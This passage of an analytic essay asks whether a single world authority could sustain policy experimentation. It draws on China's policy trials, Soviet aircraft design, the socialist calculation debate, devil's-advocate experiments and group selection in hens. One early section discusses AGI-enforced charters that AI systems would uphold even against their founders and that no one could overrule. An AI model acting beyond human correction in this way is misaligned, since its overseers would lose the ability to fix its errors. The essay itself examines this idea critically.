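The long-lived federations are only the ones that survived, and a fair count has to include those that failed. In 1952 the United Nations joined Eritrea to Ethiopia as a self-governing region with its own constitution. Ten years later Emperor Haile Selassie abolished its autonomy, and Eritreans fought for three decades before they won their independence.

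### Could AI keep the promise?

All these promises depended on people who could change their minds or lose power. Advanced AI might be another way to keep such promises, by enforcing a charter like the AGI-enforced constitution in MacAskill's account of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that such an arrangement could last for millions of years. If the founders of a singleton wrote a ban on rescues and vetoes into the charter, the AI systems could enforce it even against the founders.

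This would solve much of Williamson's puzzle. The four promises fail partly because no cheap and impartial judge knows everything that both sides know. An AI judge with access to all the accounts could tell whether the center had falsified a province's results. If it also controlled the treasury, it could block a forbidden rescue even while the province was collapsing and politicians were asking for an exception.

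The systems would also have to keep their original goals while learning about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest reloading original copies and putting decisions to a vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. If each system has an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, a majority vote of three will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 0.03 percent. But voting protects only against random errors, because systems that all share a fault from the start will vote the same way.

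The proposal also depends on being able to give AI systems the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, though they suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. Their claim is about feasibility, and they suggest that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals could never be changed.

Even a perfectly faithful enforcer would have to interpret the charter. Suppose an earthquake ruins a carefully governed province. Sending food would help its people without encouraging other provinces to govern badly, but repaying its government's debts might lead them to borrow too much. The founders could list exceptions, but they cannot foresee them all, and a longer list gives provinces more ways to present a failure as bad luck.

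An enforcer that nobody could overrule would be the highest authority in the world. The provinces would have to trust the charter instead of trusting politicians to leave them alone.

### Protecting the charter's mistakes

A charter that nobody can revoke protects its own mistakes as well as the experiments. If it guaranteed each province control over its schools and family law, it would protect a province that found a better way to raise children, and also one that treated children as the property of their parents. If people later decided that the second province was doing something terrible, the charter's enforcer would stop them from intervening.

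The United States came close to making such a promise about slavery. In March 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, Congress approved the Corwin Amendment to the Constitution, which would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in the states. The war began the next month, and too few states ratified the amendment. In 1865 the country abolished slavery by a different amendment, which would have been impossible if the Corwin Amendment had taken effect and been perfectly enforced.

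A powerful enforcer could also make moral mistakes harder to notice. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution worried about drift could keep its AI systems away from any question that made them doubt its principles. At the extreme, it would stop philosophical progress altogether. They hope few institutions would go that far. An institution that did would have little chance of correcting an error of ends.

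Allowing amendments is the obvious remedy, but a rule that lets two-thirds of the provinces change the charter also lets them rescue their friends or forbid a rival's success. A higher threshold makes both abuses and corrections harder, so an amendment rule is useful only if it stops opportunists more often than it stops honest reformers.

Delaying amendments can help separate attempts to rescue losers or stop winners from attempts to correct a grave injustice. If amendments take effect ten years after the vote, the center cannot use one to rescue a province that is collapsing now, and leaders who want to crush a successful experiment may be out of office before the change takes effect. People who think the charter permits a grave injustice will still find it worth amending. A charter can therefore make a promise believable without being permanent, as long as changing it takes longer than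 the temptation to break the promise lasts.

The victims of the injustice also have to wait. The original American Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and barred amendments to that clause until the same year. Congress passed a ban that took effect on January 1, 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. By then traders had brought in tens of thousands more people.

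## What happened when one government ran the experiments?

China since 1980 is the largest test of designed diversity so far. A single party governs more than a billion people and appoints the leaders of 31 provinces and 333 prefectures (the next tier down, usually a city and the countryside around it). The central government lets these places try different policies, then adopts some nationwide and drops others. It has also vetoed a successful policy and misread results, as the critics would expect. Even so, the economy grew by about 10 percent a year for the first three decades, according to official figures.

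### From point to surface

Chinese officials call their usual method of testing policies moving "from point to surface". *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) describes how a ministry in Beijing publishes guidelines for a policy it is considering and picks a few places to try it, or invites volunteers. Each local government writes its own plan for the trial. If the ministry likes the results, it adds more places in later waves, promotes a few as models for the rest of the country, and finally issues a national policy. Carbon trading began this way in 2011, in five cities and two provinces, and went national ten years later.

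Other policies begin when a city tries something on its own authority, and other cities may copy it. Once the central government notices, it can ban the policy everywhere, approve it for wider trials or make it national, according to *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025). It therefore has the veto that worries the critics.

Local leaders join in because it helps their careers. The party's personnel department manages appointments at every level and often moves leaders between places. Wang and Yang found that leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22.3 percent more likely to win promotion, while taking part in a failed one brought no such benefit. When a policy fails, the province survives and the ministry stops adding new places to the trial, usually without announcing that it has given up. So the Chinese system works by emulation, and it threatens officials' careers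 rather than the places they govern.

### Household farming in Anhui

The most important success of the reform years was a policy that the central government had stopped two decades earlier. In March 1961, near the end of a famine that killed tens of millions, the eastern province of Anhui introduced "responsibility fields". Until then, villagers had worked the land in teams and shared the harvest, so a family that worked harder gained little. Now a household could take charge of a plot, give its team a fixed amount of grain and benefit from whatever it grew beyond that. By the end of the year, more than four-fifths of the province's teams had adopted the scheme.

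Mao Zedong had allowed a trial, but he came to see family farming as a step back toward capitalism. Early in 1962 the party removed the provincial leader who had introduced the scheme, and in March his successors ordered villages to give it up. In July Deng Xiaoping, then one of the party's senior leaders, argued for whatever kind of farming raised output most easily. Later that summer Mao condemned household farming throughout the country, on political grounds rather than because of poor harvests. Anhui's recovery from the famine doesn't prove that the scheme worked, since the state had also begun taking less grain from the villages.

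The revival began in 1978, two years after Mao's death, during a drought. *Mao's Legacy in Anhui* (1989), the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's translation of a long piece of Chinese literary reportage, describes hundreds of thousands of people leaving the province to beg. They could not stay away for long, because militiamen in Shanghai rounded them up and sent them home in sealed railroad cars. A television crew went to Fengyang County to film rural progress and found families in rags. Old revolutionaries in the Politburo wept at the crew's ten-minute film, which had no commentary. The reportage is written for effect, but an article in The New York Review of Books also mentions a 1978 film about the same commune, shown only to restricted audiences.

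That autumn some Anhui villages began dividing their land among households. In the best-known case, eighteen farmers in Xiaogang secretly agreed to do so. Local officials tolerated this, and Wan Li, the provincial party secretary, later openly supported household farming. The party meeting of December 1978 that opened China's reform era still prohibited household farming. Beijing then allowed exceptions for poor and remote areas, put Wan Li in charge of national agriculture in 1980, and endorsed household farming nationwide in 1982. By the end of 1983 nearly all rural families were farming their own plots. The grain harvest rose by a third between 1978 and 1984, although the state also helped by paying more for crops.

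The critics can point out that one man's veto delayed this success for almost twenty years, until after his death. Defenders of designed diversity can answer that the same government later spread the policy across a huge country in about five years. It did so partly by command. Farmers in other regions told researchers that officials had instructed them to break up their collectives, which many were happy to do.

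The evidence that persuaded Beijing also came from people breaking its rules. Chen, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, observe that farmers, entrepreneurs and low-level officials began some of the country's major reforms against explicit prohibitions. So part of what looks like designed diversity was disobedience that Beijing failed to prevent. A singleton with better surveillance might have stopped the experiment in Xiaogang within days.

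### What Beijing learned from its trials

By the 1990s trials were a routine part of government. To measure how well they worked, Wang and Yang collected 19,812 official documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 trials, led by 98 ministries and commissions. About 54 percent of the trials led to a national policy. The government dropped the other policies it tested, so the trials were more than a formality.

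But a trial in an unusual place is a poor guide to the rest of the country. China's planning agency asks for sites that are "fairly representative", yet in 80.7 percent of the trials the chosen places were richer on average than the places left out. In about half of all trials, the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

Wang and Yang found that the bias toward rich places was slightly smaller in complicated trials involving several ministries. It should have been greatest there if ministries chose rich places because their officials tend to be more capable. The bias was larger when the government had not yet planned a national rollout, which is when a fair test matters most. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to politics. Local leaders with good prospects of promotion entered more trials. When a new minister took office, provinces where the minister had once worked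 received 28.8 percent more of that ministry's trials. Places with recent unrest received fewer trials.

Local leaders also tried harder than usual during a trial. Participating counties spent about 5 percent more on the relevant policy area, such as farming or infrastructure, and the increase was larger where leaders had more to gain from promotion. When a policy went national, the places that had to adopt it did not increase their spending in the same way. The trial had therefore tested the policy together with extra money and attention that the rest of the country would not get.

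This would matter little if Beijing allowed for it when judging the results. To test whether it did, Wang and Yang looked for chance events during the trials. Some counties earned unusually large sums from selling land during a trial because of their terrain and national interest rates. The money could make a county prosper but had no bearing on whether the policy was good. Even so, a doubling of a county's land revenue raised the chance that the policy would go national by 2.9 percentage points. The chance rose by 7.1 points if a new local leader took over during the trial and had career incentives one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's.

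The trials therefore greatly overstated the policies' effects. On average, a policy's effect on local growth was 74 percent smaller after the national rollout than during the trial, so a policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Among the places that had not taken part, those most like the trial sites gained most. Since the trial sites were mostly rich, the method tended to select policies that suited rich regions.

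One reform shows how much the choice of test sites could matter. From 2003 the government tried letting provinces deal directly with their counties, bypassing the prefectures in between. The first counties were much richer than average, and their economies benefited. Later waves included many poor counties, which did worse than before. Wang and Yang estimate that the reform would have had no net effect on growth nationwide, and Beijing ended the trial in 2015 without adopting it across the country. If Beijing had decided after the first few waves, it might well have adopted the reform.

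The published article, Wang and Yang (2025), reports the same biases in the choice of trial sites, in local effort and in how Beijing read the results. These biases are a serious weakness, but they do not show that China would have done better without trials, and Wang and Yang did not attempt that comparison. If every trial exaggerated a policy's benefits by the same amount, Beijing could still tell which policies were best. The harm comes from uneven exaggeration, when a lucky county or an ambitious mayor makes a mediocre policy look better than a good one. Independent states make similar mistakes when they copy the institutions of rich countries, but each can impose its mistake only on itself.

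### Officials as inventors

Wang and Yang could study only trials that Beijing had taken up. With their coauthor Luo, they then searched 3.7 million policy documents and government reports for the names of 115,679 policies in use between 2004 and 2020, to find which government had introduced each one and which others had adopted it. About 82 percent began with local governments. Nearly a third of these never spread beyond the place where they began, while about a quarter eventually became national policies or official trials. In a typical year, 63 percent of the policies in force in a prefecture had begun locally and had no central endorsement. These figures show that one authority can permit a great deal of variety, but we can learn little from them about who made the most important decisions, because a recycling scheme counts as much as a tax reform.

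Because the party regularly moves officials between prefectures, Luo and colleagues could test whether innovation depended more on the place or on its leader. They compared the same leader in different prefectures and different leaders in the same prefecture. Leaders accounted for about five times as much of the variation in innovation as places did. When the leader who had started a policy left the post, its rate of adoption elsewhere fell by 41.6 percent and never recovered.

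The policy had not changed, so its merits cannot have been the only reason it was spreading. Leaders had been promoting their own inventions while they could still take the credit. An energetic sponsor can help any policy overcome indifference, whether it is good or bad, and a good policy may stall because its inventor has moved to another city.

Competition for promotion also made officials less willing to learn from one another. Leaders with similar backgrounds, who were likely to want the same jobs, copied each other less. Shanghai auctions a limited number of car license plates and spends the money on public transportation. When Beijing needed to limit traffic in 2011, it held a free lottery instead, which gave many plates to people with little need for a car. Observers suspected that Beijing's leaders did not want to flatter a rival by copying Shanghai, although a city official said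 the lottery protected the poor.

Ranking officials against one another can discourage the emulation that designed diversity depends on. A Chinese mayor who copies a rival may help that rival win the next promotion, whereas a state that refuses to copy a successful rival may fall behind it. The effect in China was small, however. A large increase in the similarity between two leaders (one standard deviation) made a policy only 1.2 percent less likely to pass from one to the other. *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, a brief from the Stanford research center SCCEI, suggests that over time this could still have kept hundreds of good policies from spreading.

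### The change after 2013

Until Xi Jinping became party leader in late 2012, a local leader who scored one standard deviation higher on Luo and colleagues' index of innovation was 8.2 percent more likely to be promoted. Within about three years, that advantage had disappeared. Leaders who quickly adopted central policies had previously been no more likely to be promoted, but now they were 7.8 percent more likely. When Xi himself ran Zhejiang province, it ranked first in the country on the innovation index.

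Officials responded, as one would expect, by adopting more central policies. Before 2013 a typical central policy reached about ten prefectures in its first three years, and afterward it reached nearly thirty. Central policies rose from about 30 to 42 percent of an average prefecture's portfolio. Local versions became about twice as similar to the originals, which suggests that officials were adapting them less. New official trials peaked at 76 in 2013 and had fallen by nearly half by 2020. Local inventions continued to appear and still spread to about five prefectures each.

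Beijing brought this about without rescuing a failing province or forbidding a successful policy, so a charter that banned rescues and vetoes would not have prevented it. To protect a contest among its provinces, a singleton would also have to bind itself to keep rewarding the winners, and it is hard to write such a rule without deciding in advance what counts as winning.

Luo and colleagues tried to estimate the harm done by the change. They studied industrial policies, which aim to make an industry grow, because their results are easier to measure than those of an education policy, for example. They scored how well each policy's industry suited the place by dividing the industry's share of the city's business investment over the previous ten years by its share in the country as a whole. The average score was 1.23. Policies that came from Beijing scored 0.274 lower than local ones, a gap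 equal to 22 percent of the average. For example, central encouragement of wind power led Hunan and Hubei, where the wind is weak, to build turbines that their owners later abandoned.

The estimate of lost output multiplies four numbers:

annual cost = N × α × β × ȳ

N is 2,562, the number of industrial policies that would have remained local if central policies had kept their 2012 share. α is 0.274, the loss of suitability. β is 0.319, the proportional gain in output from one extra point of suitability, and ȳ is 1.962 billion yuan, the average output affected. Luo and colleagues estimate the annual loss at 580 billion yuan, partly offset by a gain of 121 billion because officials who no longer competed to invent policies had less reason to avoid their rivals' ideas.

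Multiplying the four numbers actually gives about 440 billion yuan, which would lower the ratio of costs to benefits from almost 5 to about 3.6. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, their own summary from February 2026, Luo, Wang and Yang give different figures again and do not explain the change.

| Estimated annual loss | 2025 paper, suitability judged by investment | 2025 paper, suitability judged by supply chains | 2026 summary |
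|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 580 billion yuan | 377 billion yuan | 400 billion yuan |
| Exports | 437 billion yuan | 28 billion yuan | 32 billion yuan |
| Patents | 10,486 | 11,871 | about 750 |

The evidence that central policies suited local conditions less well is fairly strong, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The calculation also leaves out other goals Beijing may have had. Its policies were more likely than local ones to promote industries important to national security, and a government worried about foreign sanctions may accept a lower return to make its own computer chips.

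### A trial that Beijing ignored

Trials helped officials pursue goals the party had already chosen, such as growth, exports and patents, but they were less useful when the party's own rules were the problem. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980 and enforced it with fines, sterilizations and forced abortions. In 1985 the government let Yicheng, a rural county in the northern province of Shanxi, allow couples two children if they married late and waited several years between births. Yicheng's population afterward grew more slowly than the country's.

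So even by the government's own standard, the harsher rule seemed unnecessary. Yet the national policy lasted until the end of 2015, thirty years after the trial began. Results like Yicheng's from an independent state would not have forced China to change its policy either. But the case shows that an authority may not act on the results of an experiment, even one it allowed.

### Were foreign rivals doing the work?

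Beijing has never been a singleton. When the reforms began, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong were all much richer than China, and its leaders knew it. Deng visited Japan and Singapore in the autumn of 1978. Around the same time, tens of thousands of people were fleeing to Hong Kong from the southern province of Guangdong. In 1980 China opened its first special economic zone in Shenzhen, just across the border from Hong Kong. Local leaders later competed for foreign investors and sold goods to foreign customers, who had no stake in which mayor was promoted. Perhaps the internal contest worked because foreign rivals gave Beijing a reason to hold it and a way to check the results.

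The history of household farming fits this explanation less well. Hunger at home prompted its revival, and the reportage about Anhui describes the old revolutionaries weeping because people were still so poor 29 years after the revolution. Chen, Li and Zhu find that the party's leaders after 1978 were divided over reform but agreed they needed better economic performance to restore the regime's legitimacy. A singleton's leaders might feel the same need, but less urgently because they would have no revolt to fear.

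China also had dangerous rivals when it made its worst decisions. In 1962 it was on hostile terms with both the United States and the Soviet Union, and in October it went to war with India. Mao still banned a way of farming that would have made the country stronger. After 2013, as competition with the United States intensified, Beijing began to reward obedience over invention. Outside pressure is therefore not enough to keep an internal contest going, and it may even give rulers a reason to tighten control.

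### Soviet aircraft

The Soviet Union offers better evidence that foreign rivals matter. Most Soviet firms had soft budget constraints and little reason to improve, but the country's aircraft designers competed hard. The government would ask several design bureaus for the same kind of aircraft, test their prototypes and send the winner to factories for mass production. In the late 1940s the Mikoyan-Gurevich, Lavochkin and Yakovlev bureaus all built swept-wing jet fighters. The state ordered thousands of Mikoyan-Gurevich's MiG-15s, a few hundred of Lavochkin's fighters and none of Yakovlev's.

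The Soviet government also let design bureaus fail. In 1949 it closed the one led by Pavel Sukhoi, though it gave him another in 1953, which produced some of the country's best fighters. The competition between bureaus achieved its purpose. When the MiG-15 appeared over Korea in 1950, it outperformed every American jet there until the United States sent its newest fighter, the F-86.

Soviet carmakers faced no comparable test, and in 1966 the government bought a design from Fiat. The obvious difference is foreign rivalry. A bad fighter plane could lose a war, whereas people who disliked Soviet cars had almost nothing else to buy. Combat also produced results that no ministry could inflate, which Chinese policy trials did not. And much of what Soviet designers learned from was foreign. The MiG-15's engine was copied from one that Britain had sold to Moscow, and the Tu-4 bomber was copied from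 American B-29s that had landed in Soviet territory during the Second World War.

But fighters and cars differed in other ways too. Military designers had first claim on money and talented engineers, and the air force was a powerful customer that could reject what it didn't like. A singleton could give ordinary citizens similar power over the firms and officials that serve them. The Soviet government never gave car buyers that power, perhaps because it had nothing to fear from them.

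### A case that could separate the two

These examples can be sorted by whether a government faced strong foreign rivals and whether it rewarded useful inventions from below.

| | Rewarded inventions from below | Did not reward them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong foreign rivals | China from about 1980 to 2012, Soviet aircraft design | China in 1962 and after 2013 |
| No rival it feared | No clear case | Tokugawa Japan for most of its history |

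The empty cell matters most for a singleton. To fill it, historians would need a government that had no reason to fear its neighbors but still held a serious contest among its regions. Qing China between its conquests of the 1750s and the Opium War of 1839 may come closest. The emperor moved governors between provinces and judged their work, though he did not run anything like the modern system of policy trials.

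A more practical test would compare different kinds of policy within modern China. When the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, some industries faced much more foreign competition, while others, such as local services, remained sheltered. The same party promoted officials in both cases. If successful policies spread just as readily in the sheltered areas, the internal contest probably did not need foreign competition to work. If they spread only in the exposed areas, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

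Luo and colleagues' records contain at least one encouraging example for the defenders. In 2006 Zhejiang introduced a household waste disposal system. Several other provinces and cities copied it over the next three years, Beijing adopted it nationally in 2010, and more than 130 prefectures have since implemented it. China faced no foreign threat over household waste. A systematic comparison could show how common such cases are, but it would only be evidence about competition among the provinces. It could not show whether Beijing would have rewarded good policies at all without foreign rivals, because Beijing had such rivals in every year the records cover.

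## Can selection be simulated?

China's leaders could always compare their country with Japan or the United States. A singleton would have nobody to compare itself with, so it would have to create the pressure of rivalry artificially. Economists argued over a smaller version of this task in the 1930s, when some socialists proposed that the government own industry and run it as an imitation of a market.

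### Playing at markets

The argument began when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed in 1920 that socialist governments could not plan rationally. If the state owns all the steel, land and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices and a planner cannot add up what a project costs. In *The Impossibility of Economic Calculation under Socialism*, a chapter of the 1949 book *Human Action*, Mises uses a city's water supply as an example. Engineers could make drinking water synthetically, he writes, and only by calculating in money could they tell that this would cost more than building an aqueduct or purifying water from nearby.

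The Polish economist Oskar Lange gave the best-known reply in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). In his plan, people choose their own jobs and spend their wages as they like, but the state owns the factories and a central board sets the prices of things like steel and machines. Factory managers must produce as cheaply as they can and keep expanding until one more unit would cost more to make than it sells for. The board corrects its prices by trial and error. Suppose it prices steel at 100 a ton, and factories order 12 million tons while the mills offer only 10 million. The board raises the price to 120. Orders fall to 10 million tons, the mills offer 11 million, and the board lowers the price again. If orders and offers change at a constant rate with the price, they will match at about 113, even though the mills have no private owners and nobody knew beforehand what steel was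 worth.

Lange also had a political reason for wanting fixed rules. According to Lampa (2022), in *Between Anti-Bureaucratism and Technocratic Democratisation*, he meant them to constrain officials who might otherwise become an autocracy out of touch with the people. A charter that stops a singleton from rescuing losers has much the same purpose.

Lange's critics doubted that the board could do the computing, that it could get the knowledge it needed, and that its managers would have enough at stake. The objection about computing has held up least well. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins had argued that planners would need to solve thousands of equations at once and could not do so in practice. Lange first answered that trial and error would solve them. Nearly thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market*, he answered that a computer could solve them "in less than a second".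 He had come to see the market as an old computing device, slow and prone to booms and slumps. But he admitted that some problems might be too complex for any computer, and that real sales would still have to confirm the computer's forecasts.

The objection about knowledge is harder to answer. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, agree that computers have settled the old debate in the planners' favor, but note that both sides had assumed a board with perfect knowledge of every resource and technique, whose orders everyone carried out. The economist Fritz Machlup, whom Huerta de Soto (2024) quotes in *Oskar Lange y la «solución competitiva»*, thought the real difficulty was getting the data to the planners. In a 1945 essay, Hayek gave the example of a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. This knowledge goes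 out of date within days, too soon for a ministry to collect it.

Modern sensors and networks could collect much of this information. They help less with facts that, as Hayek argued, only competition brings to light, such as the lowest cost of making something, because no network can transmit knowledge that does not exist yet. According to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, Hayek concluded that imitated competition would be inferior to the real thing.

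Mises thought that people in an imitation market would have too little to lose. He wrote that Lange's side wanted them to "play market as children play war, railroad, or school". The socialists made the good point that managers of large companies already run other people's money, so they could do the same for the state. Mises replied that managers are only one part of a market. Investors decide which companies get more capital, and they lose their own wealth when they choose badly. Hayek had argued similarly in 1935 that if managers do not bear the losses from their mistakes, some official has to decide which risks they may take, and that official is then really running the business.

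Instead of adopting Lange's plan, a singleton could leave ordinary goods to private companies, with real owners and real bankruptcies, and most of these objections would disappear. They would still apply to things nobody sells, such as constitutions, criminal codes and moral norms. Mises also thought that Soviet Russia and Nazi Germany could plan only because they could look up prices abroad. A singleton choosing a criminal code for the whole world would have no foreign codes to look up.

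### Do the stakes have to be real?

If Mises was right about stakes, people who risk nothing should make worse judgments than people who can lose money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Prediction Markets*, using two websites where people traded on American football games. A contract paid 100 if a team won and nothing if it lost, so a price of 65 meant traders gave the team about a 65 percent chance. On TradeSports people bet their own money, an average of $7,530 per contract. On NewsFutures they used free play money, though the richest players could spend it on a few monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

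The researchers recorded the prices at noon before each of 208 games in the fall of 2003. They measured a market's error by the probability it had given to the losing team. The average error was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money, a negligible difference. They also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human contestants. After fourteen weeks, the play-money market ranked 11th and the real-money market 12th.

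Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that play money has an advantage that offsets its weaker stakes. Traders with more money have more influence on prices, and on NewsFutures the only way to get rich was to have predicted well in the past. On TradeSports, which used real money, a bad forecaster could have inherited a fortune. A singleton might therefore get good judgments from people by offering them prizes and a reputation.

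But football was an easy test. Fans study the teams for pleasure, newspapers analyze every game, and large betting markets publish their odds. The play-money traders may have been using knowledge that other people with real stakes had produced. Only the stakes were artificial, since the actual game settled each bet and the website's owners could not change the result. One of the researchers was also the head of NewsFutures.

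Imitation has worked less well when the aim was to make people reconsider their views. In 1587 the Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood, and many organizations now appoint one before a big decision. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that pretended dissent did little good. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four people, separated by partitions, used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favored a low amount. The experimenters wrote the messages each participant saw. In these messages, two of the others agreed with the participant, while the third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high amount, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

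The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments. People who had faced the sincere dissenter then thought about both sides of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a second experiment, designed to make the imitation as close as possible to real dissent. Groups discussed a management problem while an accomplice of the experimenters typed in the same script each time. Only the dissenter with no assigned role helped the others find more or better solutions. The devil's advocate did not, even in the version where everybody knew she believed the position she had to argue. Nemeth suggests that people don't engage with someone who is playing a part, because they can't persuade her to change her mind.

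Other experiments found more benefit from devil's advocates. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), Greitemeyer and colleagues had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives. Such groups often keep funding a failing choice, but an assigned devil's advocate reduced this tendency when the members had initially disagreed. The role seems to have helped people express disagreements they already had. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave groups a problem they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong answer rarely solved it, while groups whose members started with different answers did much better, even when all of those answers were wrong.

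Nemeth herself has recommended one substitute for a real dissenter in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. People spend several days writing out why their own decision is mistaken, then defend that argument under questioning. So imitation may work if people put enough effort into it.

These results suggest that a singleton should permit disagreement rather than assign it. It would learn little by ordering a department to defend anarchism, but anarchists who want to live in their own town are sincere dissenters, and the singleton only has to leave them alone. The experiments did not test whether dissenters stay sincere when they depend on the majority's permission. The anarchists might tone down their criticism if the singleton could close their town.

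### Muir's hens

Animal breeding is closer to what a singleton would do, because a breeder creates the variants, decides which ones count as successes and ends the rest. In 1982 the American geneticist William Muir began breeding hens that could share a crowded cage without killing one another. Egg producers usually trimmed hens' beaks to limit the damage, but Muir left the beaks intact. His *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996) describes how he put each family in its own cage and kept or rejected the whole family depending on how the cage did.

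Annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth. Over the same period, the number of eggs per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

In his 1996 experiment, Muir compared the selected hens with unselected hens kept one to a cage, 9.1 percent of which died. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* tells a popular version of the story in which he also bred from the most productive individual hen in each cage, but the experiment did not include that comparison. It therefore shows that selecting whole cages can work extremely well, but not that selecting individuals would have worked worse.

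Experiments with Japanese quail do show this. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes one in which breeders tried to produce heavier birds while limiting their access to food. They selected one line only for the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight. In the other line, they also counted the effect on its cagemates' weight. After 23 cycles, the first line was no heavier and more of its birds were dying, while the second had gained about half a gram per hatch. In a later experiment, reported in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) housed some quail with relatives and others with random companions. Weight improved ten times as fast among the birds that lived with relatives, and fewer of them died (6.6 percent against 8.5). An aggressive bird in a family cage mostly harms birds that carry the same genes,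 so aggression lowers the whole family's score.

Choosing the best individuals can therefore fill a population with bullies, who do well by taking food from their neighbors. In *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about people. They imagine a psychologist with many publications who cuts corners and takes ideas from her students, and another who publishes more slowly but makes everyone around her more productive. A university that counts publications will hire the first. Judging whole research groups would give scientists a reason to help one another.

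This is an advantage of having an evaluator. An authority that notices it is rewarding bullies can start judging larger groups. China's leaders, for instance, could have made mayors more willing to copy each other by basing promotions partly on how neighboring cities did. Independent states have no one who could change the unit of competition this way.

In his interview with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, Muir describes some of the conditions for this success. He could control the size and membership of each group and decide which birds mated. He also stresses that some groups have to fail "and be allowed to fail". It is much harder to judge how well a province brings up its children than to count eggs and dead hens.

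A company that bred pigs by similar methods also got much gentler animals. Its new owners got rid of the gentle pigs because other pigs beat them up when the two kinds mixed. A singleton could protect a gentle society from a similar fate, but that protection would not be guaranteed under rivalry.

But Muir's story is also about competition between breeders. He recalls that the company whose birds he used was outraged that he had kept them in full light with their beaks intact. It did not change its methods or flourish, while another company, which already selected whole families, became the largest producer in the United States. Breeders could lose customers if they judged their hens badly. A singleton would face no such pressure, because it would keep all its provinces however badly it judged them.

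### Keeping bad ideas alive

In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked in a blog post whether a singleton could explore as well as a world of independent agents. Much of what goes wrong in large organizations comes from subordinates who pursue their own interests. Millidge expects AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to remove most of that problem. Decentralization would still have two advantages, local knowledge and exploration.

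Millidge is not very worried about local knowledge. He thinks better communication and vast computing power would let a singleton gather most of what Hayek's shipper knows, and points out that large internet companies already plan a great deal of economic activity centrally. Exploration is harder, although a singleton could easily copy evolution's exploration, because mutations are mostly random and a computer can generate random changes. Entrepreneurs explore by working hard for years on ideas that look bad to almost everyone. Most of these ideas are bad, but the few good ones lead further than random changes would.

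Millidge argues that to explore in this way, a singleton has to try paths that it thinks it knows are bad. Suppose a trial of some new institution takes 1 unit of resources, success would return 100, and the true chance of success is 2 percent. The trial is worth running, since its expected return is 2. But a singleton that puts the chance at 0.5 percent expects a return of only 0.5, so it never runs the trial or gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. Fifty independent powers would probably disagree about the odds, and any one of them would run the trial if it put the chance above 1 percent.

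Noise is one remedy, since a singleton that sometimes acts at random will eventually try everything, but very inefficiently. Millidge's better remedy is to vary the evaluators as well as the experiments. An evaluator saves resources by closing unpromising paths, but a single evaluator will make the same mistake on every path. A singleton should therefore have many evaluators with different ideas of success, and search for new ones as it does for new policies.

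Millidge's main example of rivalry by design is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the war game StarCraft II. Strategies in the game can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that practices only against its latest self may learn to beat that version and forget how to beat earlier ones. DeepMind therefore trained a league of competing agents in 2019. Some tried to beat everyone. Others, called exploiters, only had to find weaknesses in particular opponents, so they could succeed with strategies that would have failed against most others. The league also kept copies of old agents as opponents. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8 percent of the game's active human players.

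All these agents belonged to one training program with one overall objective. DeepMind could have ended any of them, but it kept the exploiters because it judged them by a different standard. This is good evidence that a single designer can produce useful variety and keep bad strategies for what they reveal. It is weaker evidence about evaluators, because the rules of StarCraft determine who has won and DeepMind didn't have to question whether winning was the right goal.

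Millidge leans toward thinking simulation is enough. He grants that today it usually isn't, since big companies rarely develop new businesses as well as outsiders do. But he blames this largely on conflicts of interest. A company doesn't want to fund a startup that will take its own customers, and is reluctant to give the founders the large ownership stake that would motivate them. The parts of a well-aligned singleton would have no such conflict. A singleton could also avoid the waste of many inventors trying the same doomed idea because they don't know about each other's failures.

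This rests on a more general belief that designed systems have usually ended up far better than their natural equivalents. That is true of many machines, but engineers could measure how fast an aircraft flew or how much a crane lifted, so machines are a less reassuring precedent where nobody agrees on what to measure.

Millidge also recognizes that the plan could defeat itself, because a singleton with many independent evaluators, each exploring different values, might start to resemble a decentralized system again or break up. It would remain a singleton only if the center could overrule the evaluators, but then they would be independent only as long as the center allowed it.

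### The evaluator problem

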